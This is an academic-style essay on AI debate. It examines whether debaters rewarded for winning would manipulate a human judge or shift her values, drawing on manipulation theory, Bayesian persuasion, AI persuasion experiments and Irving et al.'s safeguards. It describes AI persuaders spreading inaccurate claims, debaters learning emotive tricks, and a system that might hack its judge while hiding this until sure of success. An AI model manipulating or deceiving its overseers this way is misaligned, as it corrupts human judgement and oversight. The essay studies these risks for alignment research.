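Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The judge knows that both debaters want to win, but their methods may be hidden from her. If she doesn't notice that the violin is swaying her more than the survival table, its influence would be manipulative on this view.

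This definition suits the defenders of debate, because an opponent can expose the trick by pointing it out. But exposure doesn't always remove the effect. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of a woman approaching 30 who starts to see advertisements for baby products. She is an expert in targeted marketing and knows what the advertisers are doing, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A judge might likewise hear that the violin story is there to move her, agree, and still be moved. Klenk also objects that, under this definition, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it, so whether she was manipulated depends on how alert she was and not on what the manipulator did.

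### True statements from an indifferent debater

For Klenk, whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons they may have for it. Klenk first called this careless influence, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he calls it negligence. He now prefers "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made readers picture lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

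A debater rewarded only for the verdict fits this description closely. Suppose it can make two true points, one about survival rates, which gives the judge a reason to favour younger patients, and one about the violin, which gives her almost none. Training reinforces whichever point wins more often. If the survival rates win, the debater will use them, but it would have used the violin if that had worked better. So on Klenk's account, it manipulates the judge even when it shows her accurate, directly relevant figures.

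Defenders of debate can reply that the judge's decisions determine which methods training rewards. If only good reasons moved her, the winning methods would be those that revealed good reasons, and it would be odd to call the resulting debater indifferent to them. This reply is fair, but it depends entirely on how well judges can tell good reasons from everything else that might move them.

Another reply is that Klenk's account only classifies. He leaves open whether manipulation is wrong, and suspects that it often isn't when parents steer young children who can't yet follow the reasons. Condemning the debater therefore takes a further premise. The health service has one, since it asked for this judge's verdict on the assumption that reasons would decide it. (Anyone who doubts that a model can be indifferent, or can have aims at all, may apply the test to the developers instead. They might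 pass, because they chose debate in the hope that good arguments would win.)

### Whether the judge directed the change

These accounts all concentrate on the persuader, whereas Nora Ammann starts from the person whose values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. In her view, developers should therefore avoid building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

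Legitimacy in Ammann's sense concerns how a change came about, not whether the new values are better. She contrasts two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks and gradually learns to hear what a friend hears. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. She suggests that the main difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether he can slow, stop or redirect it.

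By this standard, the organ judge's change is somewhere in between. She agreed to judge the debate, which makes the change more legitimate. But if she only reads a finished transcript, she has no say in what comes next. She would have more control if she could question the debaters, take a break or walk away. Ammann describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system kept offering videos about it. Ammann finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, partly because the company's commercial interests shaped what the person saw. Rewarding debaters for winning shapes what the judge reads in much the same way.

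Critics have questioned whether a change in values must be self-determined to be legitimate. People take on many of the values of a new social group without ever deciding to, and few would call all of those changes illegitimate. One critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it's dangerous to stop halfway. A person might approve of such a change both before and after it, even though she couldn't turn back in the middle. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, but she prefers that to relying on guesses about what an idealised version of the person would approve.

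Self-determination may not be sufficient either. Someone can freely take a medicine that changes her personality in a way nobody foresaw. Or suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill she takes, and each pill makes her slightly more willing to murder. She takes each one freely, but each makes the next easier to accept. Similarly, a judge may be free to stop the debate at any point, but if the arguments are changing what she wants, they may also remove her wish to stop.

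Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against cases such as parenting and education. Even a complete version of the idea would cover only how the changed judge relates to the original judge. If the judge directed every step of the change, her new values would be authentically her own, but the public would have had no part in directing the change.

### Steering a rational judge with the truth

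A persuader can do much to sway people's decisions without lying to them or changing their values. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor.

A judge thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if that probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant did it. He chooses what investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

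He chooses a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and the test flags all of them. Of the 70 who are innocent, it flags 30 and clears 40. When the judge hears that the test has flagged someone, she works out that

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5,$$

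and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. Without an investigation she would have convicted nobody, and a perfectly accurate one would have led her to convict 30%.

The prosecutor can't do better than this. The judge satisfies the reflection principle, because a 60% chance of ending at 0.5 and a 40% chance of ending at 0 average to the 0.3 she started with. Her final probability would have to average 0.3 under any other test too. If she convicts with frequency $q$, and is at least 50% sure each time, then $0.5q\le 0.3$, so $q$ can't exceed 0.6.

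The same calculation applies to the organ judge's beliefs. Suppose she is 40% confident that younger recipients gain at least twice as many years, and will back the rule if her confidence reaches 50%. A debater that controls which study she sees could persuade her up to $0.4/0.5=80\%$ of the time.

Little in the prosecutor's conduct counts as manipulation under most accounts. He hides nothing, bypasses no one's reasoning and leaves the judge with exactly the confidence the evidence warrants. Klenk's account is the exception, because the prosecutor chose the test for its conviction rate and would have chosen it whatever reasons it revealed. There is also no preference capture, because the judge's standard for conviction stays at 0.5. A verdict can therefore follow from the original judge's values and still reflect what someone else wanted.

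Unlike the prosecutor, real debaters can leave things out. If a judge knows that the prosecutor ran a test and hears nothing about the result, she can assume that it went badly for him. But a judge supervising an AI system that knows far more than she does may have no idea what is missing.

### What a second debater adds

One reply is that an opposing debater can fill in what the first leaves out and expose any tricks. Gentzkow and Kamenica examined a version of this idea in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), and it works very well in their courtroom example.

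Suppose a defence lawyer can also commission tests. The prosecutor's test flags 60 defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge will convict them all. The defence gains by commissioning an accurate test of that group, because it clears the 30 who are innocent. If the judge instead thinks guilt in a group is possible but less than 50% likely, she would acquit everyone in it, so the prosecutor gains by having them tested accurately. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one side wants to tell her more. The testing can stop only when she knows who is guilty, and she then convicts 30% of defendants.

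The result depends on each side being able to add any further evidence that could be obtained, whatever the other has presented. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that when this condition fails, competition can leave the judge knowing less than she would have if the persuaders had worked together. In a debate, it could fail because a debater runs out of turns, because both debaters are copies of one model and share its gaps in knowledge, or because nobody has done the study that would settle the question.

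Their theory also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes with evidence, and it deals only with facts. Neither debater can commission a test that shows how much a value such as fairness should count. If one debater argues for giving a value more weight, the other can at most argue for giving it less, and the judge may adopt the weights that the more skilful debater prefers.

An opponent is least useful when both debaters gain from the same weakness in the judge. Suppose the judge gives too much weight to individual patients with names and stories. The younger-first debater has its violinist, and the opponent can describe a woman of 68 who is bringing up two grandchildren. To use invented numbers, each debater wins 50% of debates if both tell a story or neither does, but if only one does, it wins 70%. Telling a story therefore raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if the other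 doesn't tell one, and from 30% to 50% if the other does, so training will teach both to tell them.

A debater could also answer a story by keeping to the figures and telling the judge that one violinist is no basis for a national rule. If that wins 60% of debates against a story, debaters no longer gain by telling stories, and the defence of debate holds. If it wins only 45%, it is better than ignoring the story but worse than answering with another one, so both debaters will go on telling stories. Even if the judge understands the warning, it has to raise her opinion of the debater giving it more than a matching story would. A debater that has told a story of its own is also badly placed to give that warning.

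Irving and colleagues made the debaters compete for a single reward because they feared that debaters with a shared reward would collude. Competition protects the judge when one debater's trick makes the other lose, but it doesn't protect her from coming out of the debate caring more about patients with stories, because neither debater's reward depends on that change.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

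How much this matters depends on what changes people's minds, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments with a single AI persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

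Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. More psychological methods, such as recasting an argument in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and the number of checkable claims in the conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions.

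When the models were most persuasive, much of their information was wrong. Overall, 81% of the 466,769 claims were accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, only 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One part of the work comes close to rewarding a debater for the verdict. The team trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, and had the persuader send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had selected for falsehood. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be more a by-product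 of making many claims than the reason the models persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

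| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time on research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In a separate study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

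The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better ($R^2=0.89$) than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2=0.75$).

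People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up ($r=0.05$). This weakens the reply that judges select for good reasons, at least when a judge has to check the claims alone.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If the organ judge's four-point rise faded at the same rate, she would fall from 7 to about 3.6 within the year, but a training system would already have recorded the verdict she gave at 7.

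### From one persuader to two

None of these experiments had an opponent. They show how strongly a single AI system can persuade people and which methods would be rewarded, but not how much of that effect would remain if an equally capable system argued the other side. The effects might largely cancel out. The judge might also favor whichever side found more to say, or come away with a general sense of having learned a lot.

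Comparisons of debate with a single adviser by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues suggest that having an opponent helps with accuracy. False claims are the problem an opponent can handle best, because it can check them and has every reason to report them. Debate may therefore restore some of the pressure to be accurate that one-sided persuasion lacks. It does less to limit the number of claims, because answering 37 claims takes many more words than making them, and if both debaters make 37, the judge has 74 to consider.

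Participants in the Hackenburg studies also had a different task from a judge's. They gave their own opinions, weren't accountable to anyone and weren't told to reward the most useful true statement. The models mostly worked from prompts and hadn't been trained over millions of rounds to beat an opponent in front of human judges, so a trained debater might find methods that none of them used.

Above all, the studies can't separate changes in beliefs from changes in values. Agreement with a policy depends on both, and nobody measured how much weight participants gave their values. The success of factual claims and the weak results of moral reframing suggest that these conversations worked mainly through beliefs, which would be mildly reassuring about preference capture. But the researchers can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be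 more likely to include the one argument that a given person responds to, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the judge would have changed her opinion without weighing most of the claims.

### Safeguards in the design of debate

Irving and colleagues foresaw some of these problems in 2018 and proposed three safeguards.

One safeguard is to keep statements short. They worried that a very capable system might talk a human into doing something dangerous, and thought it unlikely that one short sentence could do this. If the attempt takes many turns, the opponent has time to point it out. The 2026 experiments offer some support: the AI that had to write short, slow messages was about four points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, though still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. Because the researchers limited length and speed together,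 nobody knows how much length alone contributed. Short statements also restrict what each side can add to the other's evidence, which is what competition between persuaders relies on.

The second safeguard is to instruct the judge to rule against a debater whose opponent shows that they made a misleading statement, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. One exposed flaw is enough to lose, however many other arguments the debater made. In competitive debating between humans, by contrast, teams lose credit for every argument they fail to answer, which favours the team that makes the most arguments. Under the AI debate rule, making many claims is risky because each one gives the opponent another chance to find a flaw. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and a weaker one that turns out to be misleading, the judge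 may still believe the moving one.

The third is that debaters are free to agree on an answer, so the rules never force anyone to defend a falsehood. (Rahman and colleagues assigned opposite sides, so their experiment doesn't test this.) On a question of value, this freedom could backfire. If most judges lean towards younger patients, both debaters may learn to take that side, and then nobody would argue for waiting order.

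Irving and colleagues acknowledged how much they were relying on hope. Early attempts to hack a judge might show up in the results, for example as a debater that always wins when it speaks first, but a system that waited until it was sure to succeed would give no such warning.

These safeguards mainly target deception and attacks on the judge. They do little about preference capture by honest means. A debater can urge the judge to care more about life-years without saying anything false or misleading that its opponent could expose.

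Some AI companies have published rules about how their models may influence people. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should be suspicious of any influence they wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. These rules fairly closely match the bypassing, trickery and hidden-influence accounts. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, and counts selective emphasis as a form of steering. The prosecutor's choice of test comes close to this kind of steering.

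Both documents describe how an assistant should behave towards its users, but rewarding debaters for winning does not enforce this behaviour. A developer who wanted debaters to follow such rules would have to detect breaches during training, without relying on the judge the debaters have just persuaded, and penalise them.

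## Whether the judge endorses the change before and after it

One way to find out whether a debate changed the judge in an acceptable way is to ask her. Before the debate, she can say whether she would approve of coming to give life-years four times the weight of fairness, and afterwards whether she approves of having done so. The health service could require her approval before the debate, after it, or both times.

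The two answers can combine in four ways:

| Approves in advance | Approves afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A man who thinks he cares too little about strangers volunteers at a hospice in the hope of caring more. He does, and he is glad. |
| Yes | No | A young lawyer sets out to care more about winning. She succeeds, and now wishes she cared less. |
| No | Yes | Captors brainwash a prisoner, who comes to love the regime he hated. A slaveholder comes to reject slavery. |
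| No | No | A devoted father takes up gambling, which comes to matter more to him than his children do. He hates what he has become. |

Some slaveholders would belong in the first row, because they already thought slavery was wrong and might have welcomed an argument strong enough to make them act. Others had no such doubts. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and, by his own account, had no scruples about the trade at the time. He published a pamphlet against it in 1788, but as a young captain he is unlikely to have wanted to become an abolitionist.

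The prisoner and the slaveholder would each have rejected their change beforehand, and each approves of it afterwards, so no rule based on those answers alone can accept one change and reject the other. A rule that requires approval only afterwards accepts both changes, and a rule that requires it beforehand, or at both times, rejects both. The organ judge may well be in the same position. Perhaps she would have said beforehand that fairness should never count for as little as 0.2, and now she thinks 0.2 is about right.

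### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

A judge whose values have changed assesses the change by her new values. She now gives life-years a weight of 0.8, so she thinks her old weight of 0.4 was too low and approves of the change. If the other debater had persuaded her to lower it to 0.2, she would think 0.4 was too high and approve of that change too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of judges approve of their new weights when they changed them for good reasons, and 90% approve when a debater captured their preferences. If the health service thought these two explanations equally likely, a judge's approval should raise its confidence that she had good reasons only from 50% to about 51%. Disapproval is rarer but more informative, since it raises the probability of capture from 50% to 67%. So it's worth asking the changed judge whether she approves, mainly because she might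 say no.

The original judge has the opposite bias. If she thought life-years deserved 0.8, she would probably give them 0.8 already. She can want to change, like the man at the hospice, but otherwise she will tend to see any new weight as a mistake. Requiring her approval in advance would protect her from capture by blocking nearly every change in her values, including the ones she needs.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

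Governments face a similar problem when they use nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, held that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) asks in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* whether this means their judgement before or after the nudge.

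Often it makes no difference whether we ask the person before or after the change, because they endorse it both times. Sunstein describes Edna, a professor who wants to join her university's pension plan but never gets around to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. He also describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he could stop. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset Ted so much that he quits, and he is glad too. In a quick online survey, 70% of about 200 people told Sunstein they had some problem with self-control, so he expects cases like Ted's to be common. An organ judge could resemble Ted if she already knew that moving stories swayed her more than they should, and the debate helped her resist them.

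Other cases are harder. Jonathan enjoys phoning his friends while he drives, until some vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to go ahead and stresses how much he could lose by refusing, so he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed how much he could lose by having it, Thomas would have agreed with that instead.

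The organ judge is like Jonathan if she firmly believed in her original weights, and like Thomas if she had no settled weights. In the second case, the more skilful debater has the same role as Thomas's doctor. This case is quite realistic, because people in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues often reversed their own choices within a session.

Sunstein accepts that his standard doesn't settle which of the two worlds to choose for Thomas. It still rules out results that people dislike once they have them. He admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. To decide, he would investigate directly which world is better for Thomas, or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively.

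Looking at welfare directly makes sense for Thomas, because the operation will affect how long he lives and how much pain he is in. The organ judge's verdict affects the patients' welfare but hardly affects her own. To decide which rule is better for the patients as a group, the health service would have to settle how much weight to give fairness relative to life-years, which is the question it asked her. Looking at informed choosers amounts to replacing her with an idealised judge, which raises other difficulties.

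In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* switches between two readings of that standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to one. Sunstein later shared part of this worry. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reports that Sunstein raised with L. A. Paul the concern that when a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values changed.

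### Endorsement and a person's history

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) supplied an influential reason to give the changed judge's approval weight, even if that approval is easy to produce. People have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may crave a drug equally strongly, though one wishes he didn't and the other is happy to. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Philosophers have used his idea to explain when a desire is truly a person's own, which is roughly when she wants it to move her. On this view, the judge's greater concern for life-years belongs to her if she wants it to guide her verdict.

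Critics objected that this starts a regress. If a desire counts as her own only when a second-order desire approves it, the second-order desire seems to need approval from a third, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment can end the series. He later replied that it's enough for a person to be satisfied with what motivates her, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). Satisfaction ends the regress because it isn't another desire that needs approval.

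It doesn't address manipulation, though. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is a person's own, because indoctrination can produce those desires too. A debater who persuades the judge to care more about life-years might also persuade her that only sentimental people would wish to care less. Satisfaction may be even easier to produce, since a judge who has been skillfully persuaded won't feel restless about the change.

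Many philosophers therefore look at how a desire arose. According to Weimer's *Autonomy and History* (2014), theorists of autonomy commonly hold that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history, which most of them take to mean the right origins. John Christman proposed a version of this view in 1991, which Alfred Mele quotes and examines in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). In Christman's version, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance also can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

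In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman put more emphasis on alienation. The person should be able to reflect on how she acquired a characteristic without feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Again, nothing may distort this reflection.

The health service could apply Christman's test fairly directly by showing the changed judge how the debate moved her. It might tell her that the debaters had tried thousands of openings in training and kept the ones about young musicians because those won. If she then wants her old rating back, that is good evidence against her 7. If she says the survival figures would have convinced her anyway, that is some evidence for it, though she may be wrong about what convinced her.

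This test improves on asking only whether she likes her new values, because people can like a value and still be appalled at how they got it. The brainwashed prisoner might be appalled by a film of his own interrogation, but thorough captors would also have taught him to be grateful for it. Christman can answer, surely rightly, that such a man's reflection is distorted. But then somebody has to identify the distortion without relying on the prisoner's opinion, so the test no longer rests on endorsement alone.

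Mele made the point with two characters in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she has concluded, after years of reflection, that nothing matters more to her than her work. Beth is equally talented but has other interests and is content with her life. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up eager to work all day, thinks carefully about this desire and approves of it.

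Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and that Beth, at least at first, isn't. Since they now care about the same things and endorse them equally, the difference must lie in their histories, and no interview about Beth's present attitudes would reveal it. Frankfurt held instead that if a person identifies with what moves her, how she came to be that way is irrelevant.

The health service doesn't have to decide between them. Even if Frankfurt is right and Beth's new values are fully her own, the dean picked them, so they don't show what the rest of her department cares about. Likewise, a captured verdict doesn't show what the public cares about.

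A debate is also much less drastic than brainwashing, since the organ judge could have rejected the arguments she heard. It is hard to know how much like Beth a judge can become before the judge's verdict should stop counting.

### Approving the process without knowing the result

The main repair keeps the original judge in charge but changes what she has to approve. The health service describes the debate to her and asks whether she will let her final view count, whatever it turns out to be, rather than whether she would like to end up at 0.8. People similarly agree to arbitration before they know who will win.

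This question can distinguish the prisoner from the slaveholder. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to have their politics changed by weeks of sleep deprivation. But a slaveholder might agree to listen to people who had escaped from slavery, think for as long as he liked and act on his conclusion, even if he expected to keep his view. If he then changes his mind, he can't dismiss the new view as something that merely happened to him, because he had accepted the procedure that produced it.

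The judge shouldn't know the result, because if she did, she would judge the process by it. In July 1835, a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. Its members could guess what would happen if people read the pamphlets. The repair therefore doesn't help with people who can foresee a correction and refuse to risk it, even when they badly need it.

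It also depends on the judge understanding what she approves. She might agree to a contest in which each AI system exposes the other's mistakes, without realising that both had learned to compete by telling moving stories. Her approval would then not cover the debate that takes place.

The health service can tell her more, but a full description may reveal the result. If she hears that 80% of earlier judges came to favour younger patients, she knows where the process tends to lead. The service can partly avoid this by giving her information that doesn't reveal which patients debate tends to favour. It could tell her how often debate corrects people on questions with known answers, and how far judges' weights move when the same two debaters swap sides. Practice debates on unrelated questions would also show her what the experience is like. If she learns that judges usually follow the more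 fluent debater, whichever side that debater takes, she can refuse to take part without knowing which patients the debate would have led her to favour.

A series of small changes creates a different problem. Suppose she is willing to let any one debate move her weight on life-years by up to 0.05, but would be horrified by a move of 0.4. Eight debates could each shift it by 0.05:

$$0.40\to0.45\to0.50\to\cdots\to0.75\to0.80.$$

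The judge approves each step before taking it, yet ends up changed in a way she would have refused at the start. As with the pills that made their taker more willing to murder, each step makes the next easier to accept, because it changes the judge who must approve the next one.

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) was instructed to proceed in much this way. It was to restate an event neutrally, ask a person for the reasons behind her moral rating of it, offer a comparison, and then give a few considerations favouring a preset direction. It could invite a "minor adjustment" but was never to tell her outright to raise or lower the rating. It was then to begin another round, keeping the steps small so that the argument didn't escalate. The researchers report lasting changes in values. A person who agrees to each small adjustment in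 such a conversation still hasn't said whether she endorses the overall change.

One safeguard is to let the original judge limit the total change, for example by stopping the process if her weight moves more than 0.15 from its starting value. That limit would stop the series after three steps. It would also have stopped Newton's change of view, since he quit seafaring in 1754 and published his pamphlet 34 years later. A judge could instead approve all eight debates at the start, without knowing the result, but then she would again be approving something she may not understand.

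Even if a judge understands the process perfectly, someone else may have chosen how many turns each debater gets, which models argue and how the question is worded. Suppose she would accept any of five formats, and that they would leave her weight on life-years at 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Whoever picks the format can then pick the result, and can truthfully say that she agreed to the format. The prosecutor in the earlier example had the same power over the court when he chose which test to run.

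Choosing at random among the approved formats would remove this power, though it would leave much of the verdict to chance. If the five results are that far apart, the health service should probably conclude that none of the formats measures her values very well. Letting her choose the format doesn't fully solve the problem either, since she may pick the one least likely to disturb her.

The people affected by the verdict could choose instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that it's unclear what it means to align an AI system with a person whose preferences change. They propose aligning each system with standards for its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. For debate, this suggests that patients, doctors and the public should have a say in the format before anyone uses it. The original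 judge's approval would then be necessary but not sufficient.

### Asking other people: the moral graph

Another way around the judge's bias is to ask people who haven't been through the change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, using a map of values called a "moral graph". An arrow from one value to another means that most participants thought someone would become wiser by moving from the first to the second in a particular kind of situation.

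They define one value as "wiser" than another for some situation if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one there. For example, the new value might make clear what really mattered about the old one, or balance it properly against other concerns. They borrow these ideas from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. The aim is to recognise moral learning from one step to the next without first agreeing on an ultimate moral principle.

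The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three contentious requests to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The others come from a parent whose son won't do his homework and from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The procedure then had four main steps:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond. If she answered with a slogan, it asked what she had paid attention to in real choices of her own.
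2. It turned her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to in such a choice, which she could correct. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.
4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for web pages, which gives a value more credit when it beats others that are themselves highly rated.

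In the homework case, participants agreed that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aim at a child's sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They didn't agree that moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment made a person wiser. The researchers call this kind of move a shift in focus, because the person has decided that something else matters.

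The same distinction would help in the organ case. Other people might recognise the judge's new understanding of fairness as a clearer view of what she always cared about. If she has only doubled the weight she gives to life-years, they would have less reason to call the change a gain, unless she could explain when each value should take priority and why.

The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the start, so the participants' judgements were mostly consistent with each other. In the abortion case, the value that women with relevant experience expressed most often, which the researchers named "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that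 the method can find expertise without naming the experts in advance, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one value on one question.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position.

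Klingefjord and colleagues describe that last result in the main text as agreement that the position was fair, but in an appendix as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a person can think she lost a fair vote and still believe she was right. The question they describe supports only the weaker claim, so the 89% doesn't show that people would adopt the values that beat theirs.

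The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them with instructions that made each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants read them just before voting, so they were a little like judges with one adviser and no opponent. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of how people changed instead. Another check would be to write an equally good story about someone who moved in the opposite direction. If people approved of that move too, their approval would be as uninformative as Thomas's agreement with his doctor.

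The research has since become broader, but it hasn't settled this problem. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the graph, stated the aim of training a single model that would work for people across the political spectrum. In a grant application, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord then proposed training an open-source model on synthetic data of the same kind and having crowd workers evaluate it. He notes at the end that the money came from elsewhere, but gives no results.

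Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, made the moral graph part of a larger programme for AI systems and institutions. They argue that a record of preferences can show that a society first accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not that this was progress, because it leaves out people's reasons. They want systems to represent those reasons, so that someone can check whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, and one question they leave open is how to tell whether an AI system that helps people think through their values is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating them.

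Outside approval has one clear advantage over the changed judge's own approval. Her debate didn't shape the outsiders' standards, so they won't necessarily approve of the views it left her with. Today, they would have little trouble distinguishing the prisoner's change from the slaveholder's. But in a society built on slavery, a majority might have said that the slaveholder had gone mad, and the moral graph would not have recorded his change as a gain.

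The natural people for the health service to ask are those the judge represents. It could describe her old and new views and her reasons to a sample of the public, and ask whether she had become wiser. If most said no, the service would have good grounds to set her 7 aside. If most said yes, that would be encouraging, but people can think a neighbour has grown wiser without wanting her to decide for them.

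## When an argument transforms the judge, which self counts

If the debate changed the judge deeply enough, it may be more accurate to treat her two answers as coming from two judges, one who rates the younger-first rule at 3 and one who rates it at 7. The health service then has to decide which of them it appointed. Neither can settle that neutrally, since the original judge may see the changed judge as damaged, and the changed judge may see the original as naive.

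### Experiences that nobody can preview

Much of the recent philosophy of such changes starts from L. A. Paul's work. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), she argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, which is how people usually try to decide.

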